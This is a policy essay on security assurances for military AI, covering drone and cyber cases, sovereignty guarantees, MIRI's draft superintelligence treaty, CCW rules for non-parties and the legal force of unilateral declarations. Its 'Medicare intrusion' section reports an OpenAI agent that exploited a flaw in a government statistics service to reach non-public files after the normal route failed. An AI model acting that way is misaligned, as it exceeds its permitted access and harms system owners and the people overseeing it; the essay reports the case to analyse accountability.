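In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a promise for a more extreme situation, in which the United States has AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work and its rivals do not. Some writers expect this to bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all other states and keep doing so. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is possible, but they worry that a rival that believed it was possible might attack first. They suggest that the United States promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, which they call "trampling" it. The promise is meant to make the United States safer by giving rivals less reason to start a war.

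The promise covers only threats to a country's existence. A state that made it could still use AI to sabotage a port, or help an ally seize a border province, and claim that the victim's survival was never in doubt. The promise might satisfy a nuclear-armed rival whose main fear is losing its deterrent, but smaller states have many other fears, most of which it would not address.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes something similar, called sovereignty guarantees. A state assures others that its AI development will not threaten their sovereignty, even if it becomes much stronger than they are. In one version, the state promises not to develop technology that would undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents, which helps nuclear-armed states and the allies they protect. In the other, it promises not to deploy powerful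 non-nuclear offensive capabilities that would threaten others, which extends the protection to states without nuclear weapons.

Sovereignty guarantees restrict what a state builds or deploys, so others could discover a breach before an attack. They also place greater demands on the state that gives them. In January 2025, President Trump announced a large expansion of American missile defences, the Golden Dome. If the United States promised not to undermine other countries' deterrents, it would have to explain how effective those defences may become. The non-nuclear version requires distinguishing offence from defence, which Aarne and Petrie admit is awkward because a state could describe a strike on an enemy's bases as defensive. They imagine autonomous drones trained to refuse offensive missions, but call this one of the most speculative ideas in their report.

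Countries that are behind in AI might also doubt that they should ask for a sovereignty guarantee. The alternative, which Aarne and Petrie call a balance-of-power guarantee, stops any state from getting far ahead, for example by capping the computing power used to train models. Leading states would much prefer to give a sovereignty guarantee, since it lets them keep their lead. But weaker states have more leverage now than they would years later, when they would be too far behind to bargain if a new and threatening technology appeared.

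Checking either kind of promise would be very hard. A treaty can limit a known technology, as one did with missile defence, but to rule out unforeseen technologies, others would have to monitor the state's entire research effort. Patell and Guest reach a similar conclusion about promises to build only AI that cannot or will not help to trample anyone. A rival would have to believe that the AI systems it knows about are harmless and that there are no secret ones. To confirm that there are no secret systems, inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power across the United States, which a small outside state could not do by itself.

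No government appears to have proposed a positive assurance against attacks with AI, but Britain's 1995 offer of practical help to the victims of a nuclear attack suggests what one might contain. The giver might send specialists to clean infected networks, share warnings about flaws in common software, or lend equipment for shooting down drones. The recipient would know if the promise was broken, because the help would not arrive. But specialists who repair a country's networks also learn how they work, which a state that has stayed out of the giver's agreement may not want.

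### Four attacks

The table applies these promises to four cases. In the first three, the state that gave the assurance is responsible for the attack or supports it. In the fourth, someone else attacks, and the question is whether the state that gave the assurance owes help.

| Promise | Drone strike with AI target selection | AI-assisted cyberattack on a power grid | AI intelligence passed to an ally | Unordered attack by a private developer's agent |
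|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans decide on the use of force | Broken if no person made the decision | Broken if no person made the decision and the attack counts as force | Kept if the ally's officers decide | Unclear, since no government decided anything |
| No autonomous weapons against the recipient | Broken if no person approved the target | Broken only if "weapon" includes software | Kept | Kept |
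| No AI-enabled attack on nuclear command or essential services | Broken only if the strike hits one of these | Broken | Kept, unless the promise covers assistance | Kept, unless the promise covers private actors |
| No use of advanced AI to threaten survival | Kept, unless the strike is part of something much larger | Kept, unless the damage is extreme | Broken only if the intelligence exposes forces that survival depends on | Kept |
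| Sovereignty guarantee | Broken if the drones are a forbidden offensive capability | Broken if the software is a forbidden offensive capability | Possibly broken if the AI can find hidden nuclear forces | Possibly broken if the state had promised to control private development |
| Help with defence | Owed if the recipient can show AI was involved | Owed if the recipient can show AI was involved | Owed only if the wording covers indirect uses of AI | Owed if the wording covers accidents |

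These answers assume that everyone knows what happened, which the recipient of an assurance often will not.

### A drone strike

If drones hit an ammunition depot and onboard software chose which buildings to strike, the recipient would know it had been attacked, and radar tracks and wreckage would often show where the drones came from. But many armed forces use the same drone models, and the sender can deny involvement or let a partner claim the attack. When drones and missiles struck Saudi Arabia's Abqaiq oil plant in 2019, the Houthis in Yemen claimed responsibility, while the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran.

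Even if the recipient identifies the sender, it still has to show that software chose the target. A powerful processor in the wreckage proves only that the drone could have chosen its own target. If a drone kept flying accurately after jamming cut its radio link, it was probably steering itself, but an operator may have picked the target beforehand. Aarne and Petrie note that even with an AI chip designed to report on its own use, it would be hard to determine whether the chip was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was delivering parcels or bombs. Investigators are unlikely to learn more from a burnt circuit board. The giver could therefore break a promise about autonomous weapons and insist that an officer had approved every target.

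A promise not to send any armed drones into the recipient's territory would be much easier to check. It would also restrict the giver much more, since it would cover ordinary remotely piloted aircraft, and few governments would promise this to a country they might have to fight.

### A cyberattack

Suppose an AI system finds a flaw in a power company's network and uses it to black out a city. The blackout is obvious, but the intruder may have been in the network for months, and a recipient that looked only for damage would miss that earlier intrusion. Tracing the intrusion to a government usually takes intelligence as well as technical evidence, and small states have less of both. Proving that AI was responsible is even harder, since malicious code can look the same whether a person or a model wrote it.

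The recipient would also want to know whether anyone had ordered the attack. Sisson warns, according to The Straits Times, that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the victim might be unable to tell this from a deliberate attack. If the target were a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide. Jiang wants a military hotline because automated exchanges between the two countries' systems could escalate too fast for people to intervene.

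Part of this difficulty comes from limiting the promise to AI. If the giver promised not to attack power grids or hospitals by any cyber means, the recipient would need to establish only who was responsible. Nuclear command is harder to cover because spying on a command network and preparing to disable it look alike at first. A useful promise would have to forbid entering the network at all, and intelligence services would resist that.

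### Intelligence for an ally

In the third case, the giver uses AI to search satellite images for the recipient's air defences and passes the coordinates to an ally, which bombs them from ordinary aircraft. The giver has used no weapon, and the ally's officers made the decisions. This would break almost none of the promises in the table, although the giver's AI made the attack possible.

The recipient would see the bombs and the aircraft that dropped them, but it would have no direct evidence of where the coordinates came from. It might suspect outside help if a weak air force suddenly became very accurate. Suppliers sometimes disclose their role, as the United States did when it publicly paused its intelligence sharing with Ukraine in March 2025 and then resumed it. Without an admission or a leak, though, the recipient would probably never prove a breach. Responsibility is also hard to assign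 when allies fight together. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, recently pointed to AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran, where observers on the ground would struggle to establish which country's software had selected a particular target.

Drafters could borrow the word "sustain" from the exceptions in the nuclear assurances and use it to restrict the giver, who would promise not to use AI intelligence to sustain an attack on the recipient. That would close the gap in the text but would not make a breach easier to detect. It would also conflict with the giver's alliances, because most allies expect to receive intelligence in wartime.

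An assurance could matter more to a nuclear-armed recipient. According to the Future of Life Institute brief, China relies on mobile missile launchers that the United States cannot easily locate, and AI surveillance that found them all would undermine China's deterrent. A guarantee not to develop technology that undermines deterrents might cover such surveillance, even if no one had fired a weapon.

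### The Medicare intrusion

A mild form of the last case has already happened. In June 2026 OpenAI set an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, to look for public statistics on how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*, the agent failed to get the data by the normal route, found a flaw in the Medicare statistics service and used it to reach internal files. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that it accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had not intended this and that the files contained no individual patient records.

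OpenAI found the intrusion, which Australia had not detected, while reviewing its models' activity, in July or mid-August (TechRadar gives both). On 10 September, more than ten weeks after the intrusion, it emailed the agency that runs the service. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) cites emails and texts showing further delays in Canberra. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that the breach was "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that it "might not have been discovered" without the email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, and that the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of similar incidents.

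Australia, a wealthy American ally with a capable cyber agency, missed a fairly simple intrusion and learned who was responsible only because the company chose to tell it. A government on bad terms with Washington might not be told, or might not believe what it was told. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's achievements as an extension of American state power. If an American company's agent broke into a ministry in Beijing, officials there could easily conclude that the US government had sent it.

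Conversely, a government could order an attack through a company's agent and then call it a malfunction. The victim's logs might look the same whether the attack was ordered or accidental, so investigators would need the company's records of what it had instructed the agent to do. OpenAI is currently searching about 50 petabytes of its own data for incidents like this one, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age. No foreign government could do that search without the company's cooperation.

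Most of the promises in the table would not cover the Medicare intrusion, because there is no sign that the US government ordered it, and reading files is not a use of force. The state giving the assurance could more usefully promise to make its developers report such incidents and to pass each report to the affected state within a fixed number of days. Australia is considering mandatory reporting, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome this. But Australia can impose such a rule because OpenAI does business there. A country where the company has no customers or offices would have to rely on the US government to pass on the warning.

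## Which outside states are covered, and on what conditions

Long before AI, diplomats writing the laws of war had to decide what a treaty's parties owed to states outside it, because parties often fought non-parties. Early treaties gave outside states no protection, but later ones protected those that followed the rules.

### The Geneva Protocol and the Geneva Conventions

The Hague Convention of 1907 on land warfare applied only if every state in a war had joined it, so one small belligerent outside the convention was enough to release all the others from it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons, has no such rule, but its parties accepted the ban only "as between themselves". Dozens of them stated this limit explicitly in reservations, which are statements a state makes when joining a treaty to limit what it accepts. Britain's first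 reservation excluded any state that had not ratified the protocol. Its second allowed Britain to use gas against an enemy if that enemy or one of its allies used it first.

Japan had signed the protocol but not ratified it, so in the Second World War Britain could have used gas on Japanese troops without breaking its treaty promise. The United States had not ratified it either, but in June 1943 President Roosevelt declared that the country would not use gas unless its enemies, who included Japan, did so first. If the United States had been a party, this would have been an assurance to an outside state, conditional on that state's own restraint. Britain and France have since withdrawn their reservations, having joined later treaties that forbid them to possess such weapons.

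The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 protect the wounded, prisoners of war and civilians. Under their common Article 2, if a state outside the Conventions "accepts and applies" their provisions in a war, the parties must apply them to it in return. When the Korean War began, none of the main belligerents had ratified the Conventions. North Korea said in July 1950 that it would observe the rules on prisoners, but its forces went on to starve and kill many of those they captured. A state that behaved like this would not meet the condition, because it would have accepted the provisions without applying them.

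Every state has now joined the Conventions, so the clause has little practical use, but it remains a good model. Its drawback is that an outside state's claim under Article 2 depends on its record of compliance, whereas a party's soldiers keep their protection even if their government violates the Conventions. Customary law would still protect the outside state's prisoners, but there is no settled custom on military AI that would offer similar protection.

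### If the rules on autonomous weapons become a CCW protocol

Article 7 of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons repeats the formula, requiring the outside state to accept and apply the convention or the relevant protocol. The state must also notify the UN Secretary-General, who informs the parties.

Suppose the instrument due in 2028 becomes a protocol. It would take effect six months after twenty states had accepted it. According to Yeni Şafak, the conference's president said the talks would clarify which weapons governments can prohibit under humanitarian law and which they can only regulate. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Suppose also that governments adopt those bans and restrictions,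 and that France accepts the protocol but the United States does not.

Iran, which is outside the convention, could then be at war with both France and the United States. If Iran notified the Secretary-General and kept to the protocol, France could no longer send drones that select Iranian soldiers as targets by themselves. The United States still could, so Iranian troops facing a combined force would gain little.

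Article 7 would also help states that had joined the convention but declined the protocol. Russia could refuse the protocol for years, then accept it during a war and claim protection from every opponent that had joined it. Those opponents would surely dispute whether Russia was applying the rules, and the convention gives nobody the authority to decide.

Article 7 applies only during armed conflict and occupation. A country that abstains in peacetime gets nothing in return until a war starts, and a threat or an isolated cyber intrusion may never trigger the article. It does not require an outside state to give up its weapons unless the protocol itself does, and the convention's protocols mostly concern use, though the one on blinding lasers also forbids parties to transfer them to any state. If the experts recommend a non-binding text, Article 7 will not apply, because it covers only the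 convention's protocols.

An AI-capable state that accepted the protocol could fix much of this on its own. It could declare that, in peace as well as war, it will observe the protocol towards any outside state from the day that state gives notice of its acceptance.

### MIRI's draft agreement on superintelligence

Proposals for agreements on the most advanced AI address a different worry, that an outside state might build an AI that kills everyone. One of the most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. It contains fifteen draft articles for a coalition led by the United States and China, and defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. To keep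 AI well short of that level, the draft would ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

Under the draft, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Sales between parties carry a presumption of approval, and sales to outside states carry a presumption of denial. Sellers would also need authorisation to supply an outside state with ordinary processors made to a 28-nanometre standard or better, such as those in many phones and cars.

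If there is "credible evidence" that any state is trying, or about to try, to build superintelligence, a party may take what the draft calls Protective Actions. It may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or bomb the building. Outside emergencies, it should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and may not be a pretext for regime change or taking territory. The acting state must publicly explain what it is targeting and when it will stop. No party has to take part (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026), but none may impede "reasonable measures" by the others. A state that withdraws must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it can still be targeted afterwards.

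The draft is this harsh because Scher and colleagues think a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US-China pact without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. In a post on countries outside the agreement, MIRI's governance team also lists more ordinary dangers. Members could move forbidden research abroad, AI researchers could emigrate, and foreign firms with no safety costs could undercut those in the coalition.

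Scher and colleagues defend putting military action in the agreement's text by arguing that states already attack programmes they fear, as the United States and Israel did when they bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Written rules might deter a project and limit abuse if deterrence fails.

Much of this depends on accepting the danger. The draft's supporters think that even a 10% chance of extinction justifies extreme measures, but a government that puts the risk far lower will see the draft as permission to bomb other countries' computers. The legal argument is also weak. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one on any ordinary reading. The parties agree not to treat a Protective Action as aggression, but a state that never joined has not agreed to this and could lawfully resist.

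*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a related scheme, in which rival powers deter one another from building dominant AI by threatening sabotage, could escalate, since a state that fires missiles at a data centre may start a nuclear war. The MIRI draft reduces that risk between Washington and Beijing, provided both stay in, but not with a nuclear-armed outsider such as Russia. The military clause would probably most frighten small countries, which are the least likely to build superintelligence.

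A negative assurance could still fit this design. The draft allows force only against superintelligence projects and the steps towards them, so a party could promise not to use AI-enabled force against outside states for any other reason. MIRI's plan for reaching the agreement in stages begins with a similar pledge, in which the United States and China would jointly renounce the first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. As summarised, the pledge is not limited to attacks on each other.

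The exception for superintelligence would be hard to keep narrow, however, because the draft presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits aims at superintelligence, whatever the trainer says. An outside state could forfeit its assurance by training an oversized translation model, yet keep it while stockpiling large numbers of small autonomous drones. MIRI also counts security among the benefits of membership and might not want outsiders to get it without giving anything in return, since they could then have less reason to join.

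### A coalition without the superpowers

The United States and China may never agree to lead such a coalition. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes that other countries start without them. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both world GDP and world population. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to all non-members, and imports of AI services from them. If a non-member crossed agreed red lines in AI research, the penalties would escalate from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence.

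According to the proposal, middle powers cannot win a race to superintelligence. Their alternative is to ally with a superpower and hope that it respects their sovereignty after it wins, which the proposal calls the "Vassal's Wager". Members would impose penalties together so that any retaliation fell on all of them, but the United States could threaten one member with tariffs and another with the withdrawal of US troops until the weaker ones left. The proposal also concedes that a superpower confident of reaching superintelligence might accept complete isolation for a time.

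A military assurance makes little sense here, because the strong states are outside the agreement. The United States does not need middle powers to promise not to attack it with drones. A promise about trade would be more useful. Penalties tied to published red lines already give outside states some assurance that they will avoid the worst measures if they do not cross those lines. But the basic trade restrictions apply to every non-member, including a poor country with no AI research. Members could exempt any outside state that kept to the red lines, but this would make membership less attractive.

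### What the outside state must do

The conduct required of an outside state depends on what the agreement restricts. A condition on use, like the one in Article 7, is easier to check than a condition on possession, but it lets a country build up a stockpile. A condition on possession is stricter and suits nuclear weapons, but it works badly for drones because a software update can turn a drone that waits for an operator's approval into one that does not. MIRI's limits on chips and training are easier to measure than either, but they don't cover what a state's army does.

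To qualify for the assurances, an outside state should not have to accept stricter limits than the agreement places on its parties. If the parties may keep certain autonomous weapons under restrictions, an outside state that observes the same restrictions should qualify too. A stricter condition would look like a demand that outsiders disarm while the parties keep their weapons, and most governments would refuse it.

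Foreign equipment on a country's soil needs its own condition. A condition about what a country has on its territory, like the Soviet one of 1978, is reasonable for nuclear weapons, because a government knows whether it has let an ally store warheads there. But it may not know what the customers of a foreign-owned data centre are running. A fair condition would count military use of the data centre against the host country only if its government knew about it and let it continue.

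### Who decides, and what happens in the meantime

The simplest arrangement is to let the state giving the assurance judge whether the recipient has met the conditions, as the nuclear assurances do. This is also the most dangerous arrangement for the recipient, because the giver may be wrong. In 2003, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that had ended years before, while UN inspectors were asking for more time.

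MIRI's draft has the same weakness. A party decides for itself that its evidence is credible and acts, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. The council would initially consist of the United States and China and would decide by consensus, so either could block a finding against itself. A companion text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a council of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states, which would decide by majority. No single power could veto a finding against itself, but an outside state would still have no seat.

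Existing agencies separate fact-finding from punishment. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) describes how inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency report to a board of 35 countries, which can refer a case to the Security Council. Thirteen of the board's seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology. The agency cannot impose sanctions itself. The process is slow, and any permanent member of the Council can veto action, but at least the accuser does not write the finding against the accused country.

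The first evidence against an outside state may come from someone with an interest in the outcome. An opposition group that wanted to overthrow Iran's government exposed its secret nuclear work in 2002, as Wasil and colleagues recount. Inspectors confirmed the group's claim. A similar accusation about an outside state's AI programme might be false, and there is no AI inspection agency to check it.

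Some of the procedures that MIRI drafted for parties would suit outsiders well. A party that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the council approves an inspection, both the accuser and the accused must accept the inspectors. But only a party can start the dispute procedure, even for complaints about misuse of Protective Actions. An outside country bombed by mistake would have to find a party willing to complain for it, and the draft provides no compensation.

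The text must also state whether the promise remains in force during an inquiry into a suspected breach. If suspicion alone suspends the promise, the giver can end it at any time by claiming to suspect a breach. If the promise holds until someone proves a breach, a guilty state can delay inspectors while it finishes its weapons. For most military AI, the risk of delay seems more tolerable, because the giver keeps its ordinary forces and can defend itself if attacked.

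### Allies of a hostile AI-capable state

A state that gives an assurance will not want it to protect countries that help its enemies, which is why four of the 1995 nuclear assurances had an alliance exception. Britain's gas reservation went further, because a country that had never used gas would lose its protection if one of its allies used it.

Excluding every ally of a holdout would be simpler but much worse. If China gave an assurance and the United States remained a holdout, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines would all lose protection, though they have some of the strongest reasons to want it. If the United States gave the assurance and Russia were the holdout, the rule would exclude Kazakhstan, which has a defence treaty with Moscow but has stayed out of the war in Ukraine.

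A better test is whether the recipient takes part in an attack. Sending troops would count, and letting the holdout launch drones from the recipient's airfields probably would too. Data sharing is harder to classify. An ally might, for example, share radar tracks with the holdout every day under an agreement signed decades ago. If the declaration treats all such sharing as participation, few allies could qualify. It could instead count only information that the recipient supplies for a particular attack, but the state giving the assurance would rarely be able to prove that the information was supplied for that purpose.

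### Losing protection and getting it back

Under Article 7, an outside state loses its claim when it stops applying the rules, and the wording suggests that it could recover the claim by applying them again. This may be too generous to a state that breaks the rules whenever doing so is useful. An assurance could instead lapse only after a serious violation, as the British nuclear assurance does, and resume only after someone confirms that the violation has ended.

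The giver may also decline to restore protection that the recipient has earned back. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in exchange for relief from sanctions. Inspectors reported that Iran was complying, as Wasil and colleagues note, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran then reduced its compliance. An outside state asked to dismantle a weapons programme would remember this, so the declaration should say that protection returns automatically once the inspectors confirm compliance.

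Under MIRI's draft, a Protective Action can end in three ways. The coalition can certify that the forbidden work has stopped, the target can verifiably give up or destroy its chips, or the acting party can decide that the threat has passed. The first would also work for an assurance if the accused state could request the certificate itself.

### A sample declaration

The following text is an illustration. No government has made or proposed it. It assumes an agreement that prohibits certain autonomous weapons.

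> We will not use autonomous weapons, or threaten to use them, against any state that is outside the agreement and neither acquires nor uses the weapons it prohibits. We will not launch cyberattacks on such a state's power, water or hospital networks. A state qualifies by notifying the UN Secretary-General that it accepts these conditions. Foreign-owned computers on a state's territory count against it only if its government knows that they serve prohibited weapons and allows this to continue. A state may belong to an alliance and remain protected, but if it takes part in an armed attack on us or our allies, it loses protection until the attack ends. If we suspect a violation, we will give the state our reasons. It then has 10 days to reply and a further 30 to admit inspectors acceptable to both of us. Our promise remains in force unless the state refuses inspection or a panel finds a serious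 violation. We will name one member of the panel, the accused state another and the Secretary-General the third. Protection returns when the inspectors confirm that the violation has ended. We will give 12 months' notice before changing or withdrawing this declaration, and no change will take effect during an armed conflict between us and a state it protects.

### The accused data centre

Suppose a small outside state has sent its notification. A company from a holdout runs a data centre near the small state's capital, with computing power equal to 2,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and sells translation and weather forecasting to customers across the region. The small state's army rents a little of the capacity to run its payroll.

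Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably find data centres down to about five times this size, so the giver's information is patchy. The giver knows that officers visit the building and that the company also supplies the holdout's armed forces. Its analysts wrongly conclude that the centre is training software to choose targets for the holdout's drones.

If the giver alone judged compliance, the host could lose its protection the same day without being told what it was accused of. Under the sample declaration, the giver must state its reasons, and the host has ten days to reply. In this case the host replies that the officers came about the payroll. The giver does not believe this, so the host has to admit inspectors.

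Inspectors can count the chips in a morning, but finding out what the chips do is much harder. Scher and colleagues expect that reliable checks would at first require continuous physical access to the hardware. The company that owns the chips may refuse to open its customers' files, and its home government may tell it to refuse. The host would then have to enter a site full of foreign property by force or risk losing its protection under clause 5. A revised clause should either give the host credit for doing everything in its power or let inspectors rely on power records and samples of activity when the owner will not cooperate.

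If the inspectors get in, they find weather models, so the panel has no violation to report. The promise has remained in force throughout, but the host has lost some customers and had a month of worry. The giver of the promise has lost nothing and could make the same accusation again next spring, which is a defect in the arrangement. Requiring the giver to publish the result would at least embarrass it.

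In a variant of this case, the inspectors discover that a drone manufacturer from the holdout has been renting part of the centre under another company's name. The host did not know, so clause 3 keeps the host protected if it ends the contract. If the host lets the work continue, the giver can take the case to the panel.

This timetable would be too slow for a coalition trying to prevent superintelligence. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100 chips would need about two years to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations. At the same efficiency, 2,000 of them would reach it in less than six days, before the host had to answer the first letter.

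## Whether a unilateral declaration binds the state that makes it

The sample declaration commits the state making it to give twelve months' notice before any change. If the declaration has no legal force, that state could ignore the clause and withdraw the promise immediately. International law allows a state to bind itself by its own statement, without a treaty or anything in return. The leading example is France, which became legally bound this way in 1974 although it had never said it wanted to be.

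### The Nuclear Tests judgments

Between 1966 and 1972 France repeatedly tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere around Mururoa, a Pacific atoll about 6,000 kilometres from the Australian mainland. Australia asked for a formal assurance that the tests would end, and when France refused, Australia and New Zealand each sued it in 1973. France did not appear in court. In June 1973 the court ordered it to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australia while the case continued, but France held two more series of tests.

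French officials then began to say that the atmospheric tests were ending. On 8 June 1974 the president's office announced that France would be "in a position" to move to underground testing after that summer's series. A note to New Zealand two days later added that the summer's atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events". President Giscard d'Estaing told a press conference in July that he had made it clear this round would be the last. In October the defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. When someone remarked that he had left out "in the normal course of events", he agreed.

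The International Court of Justice (1974) held that a state must keep to a declaration that it makes publicly and with the intention of being bound. No other state has to accept the promise, reply to it or give anything for it, and a spoken promise counts as much as a written one. A court works out the intention by interpreting the statement, which it should read narrowly because the state is limiting its own freedom. The Court based the rule on good faith, since other states may rely on such declarations. It decided in December that France had bound itself to stop atmospheric nuclear tests, although Australia's attorney-general had said in September that a speech by the French foreign minister fell far short of an undertaking to stop.

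The Court found that France, through its statements as a whole, had promised the entire world to hold no more atmospheric tests in the South Pacific. It also found that France had not kept an "arbitrary power of reconsideration". Because the promise gave Australia what it wanted, the Court closed the case without deciding whether the tests had been illegal.

This was convenient for the judges. *Word Made Law*, an article on the judgments, argues that the Court chose not to confront whether the tests were illegal, and that nuclear powers might well have ignored a ruling against them. The evidence that France intended to be bound was thin, because France had always maintained that its tests broke no law and none of the statements mentioned a legal commitment. A court with no such reason to avoid ruling on legality might demand better evidence of intention.

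France's promise also covered only atmospheric tests. When France resumed underground testing in 1995, New Zealand went back to the Court, which dismissed the request because the 1974 case had concerned only atmospheric tests. Similarly, a state that had promised not to use autonomous weapons could still use software that recommends targets to an officer.

### Statements that did not bind

The Court has since been more reluctant to find such declarations binding. In 1975 Mali's president, Moussa Traoré, told a news agency that his country would accept an African mediation commission's ruling on its border with Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso), even if the line ran through Mali's capital. In 1986 a chamber of the Court found that this statement created no obligation. The two states could easily have signed an agreement to accept the commission's findings, but had not. France, by contrast, could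 hardly have signed an agreement with Australia without appearing to concede that its tests were unlawful.

In the same year the Court found that Nicaragua's revolutionary government had not bound itself by telling other American states that it would hold free elections. In 2006 it considered a statement by Rwanda's justice minister that the country would shortly withdraw its reservations to human rights treaties. The Court accepted that such a minister may sometimes bind the state, but found this statement too vague, partly because it set no date. In 2018 it rejected Bolivia's argument that Chile's repeated offers to negotiate over access to the sea obliged it to negotiate.

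The Mali ruling makes it harder to argue that assurances on military AI are binding, because a government that could have signed a treaty with an outside state but issued a declaration instead may appear to have wanted something less than a legal obligation. The government can remove this doubt by stating that it intends to be bound. Egypt came close to doing so in 1957, when it promised to keep the Suez Canal open to shipping, called its declaration an international instrument and registered it with the United Nations. Because a statement of intent is so easy to add, a government that omits one has probably done so on purpose.

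The International Law Commission (2006), a UN body of legal experts, condensed these rulings and state practice into ten Guiding Principles, which are the standard summary of the law, though not a treaty. A declaration binds a state only if it is "clear and specific" and comes from someone with authority to commit the state. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers have that authority automatically, and other officials may have it within their own fields. A defence minister's promise about drones might therefore bind the state, but an AI company's promise would do so only if the government had authorised the company to speak for it.

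A court should also consider the circumstances and how other states reacted. These count against treating the nuclear assurances of 1995 as binding, although the five governments made them publicly and in fairly precise terms. In 2005 Víctor Rodríguez Cedeño, who was preparing the subject for the International Law Commission, concluded that they were mainly political statements. He noted that the nuclear powers had told the Court that using nuclear weapons could sometimes be lawful. That is weak evidence, because a government can believe this about a war with another nuclear power and still have given a binding promise to a state without nuclear weapons, such as Peru. His better evidence is that Iran, Pakistan and Malaysia had all responded to the statements by asking for legally binding ones, which suggests they did not think they had received any.

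Later wording from the states that gave the assurances supports him. NTI's *Proposed Internationally Legally-Binding Negative Security Assurances (NSAs)* quotes a 2022 joint statement in which the United States, Britain and France described their promises to nuclear-weapon-free zones as "legally binding obligations", but their general promises only as "existing national security assurances".

If a state complains that an assurance it has received is not binding, it helps to show that the assurance isn't. An outside state that receives an assurance on military AI would do better to reply in writing that it regards the assurance as binding and is relying on it, even while campaigning for a treaty.

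### Withdrawing a binding declaration

A state may withdraw a binding declaration, but not arbitrarily. Under the last of the Guiding Principles, a court should consider any terms on withdrawal in the declaration, how far the recipients have relied on the promise, and whether circumstances have changed fundamentally. The International Law Commission left the list open, so other factors could also count.

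The notice clause in the sample declaration would therefore help both states. The recipient would know how long it had to prepare, and a giver that observed the clause could argue that its withdrawal was not arbitrary. Britain's right to review its nuclear assurance would help Britain in the same way, if that assurance were binding at all. An outside state could show reliance by pointing to a weapons programme it had cancelled, or to drones it had decided not to buy. It would need records of those decisions, because a state that never wanted autonomous weapons did not forgo them in reliance on an assurance.

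A giver might try to escape its assurance by claiming that progress in AI had changed the circumstances. The International Law Commission allows this argument only within the strict limits of treaty law, under which the parties must not have foreseen the change and it must radically transform their obligations. In 1997 the Court refused to let Hungary abandon a dam project on the Danube on such grounds, partly because new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen. Every government expects AI to improve, so a giver could hardly call a better model unforeseen. It might have a case if an opponent suddenly became able to disable its entire nuclear force.

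A state cannot impose obligations on another by declaration unless the other clearly accepts them. It can, however, make abstention a condition of its assurance, so that a recipient that buys the forbidden weapons loses protection but breaks no law. The sample declaration goes further than it needs to by asking the outside state to notify the UN that it "accepts these conditions". The state giving the assurance could later argue that this notice was a binding promise to abstain. A cautious recipient would add to the notice that it is claiming the protection without accepting any obligation.

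### Rights under a treaty the outside state has not joined

The parties to an agreement could instead write the assurance into the agreement itself. Articles 34 to 37 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties cover states outside a treaty, which the Convention calls third states. (The United States and France are not parties to the Convention, but the United States accepts many of its rules as customary law.) Article 34 sets the general rule that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent.

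The convention makes rights much easier to create than obligations. Under Article 35, an outside state takes on an obligation only if the parties intend this and the state expressly accepts it in writing. Under Article 36, it gains a right if the parties intend to give it one and it assents, and its assent is presumed unless it indicates otherwise. The parties can grant the right to one state, a group of states or all states, and any state that uses it must meet the conditions attached. Under the UN Charter, for example, a state outside the UN may bring a dispute of its own to the Security Council if it first accepts the Charter's duties on peaceful settlement for that dispute.

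An AI treaty could likewise provide that its parties will not use certain weapons against any outside state that observes the same ban. The outside state would not have to sign anything. If a party attacked it with those weapons, the outside state could complain of a breach of its own rights. Without such a provision, it would have to depend on another party to take up the matter.

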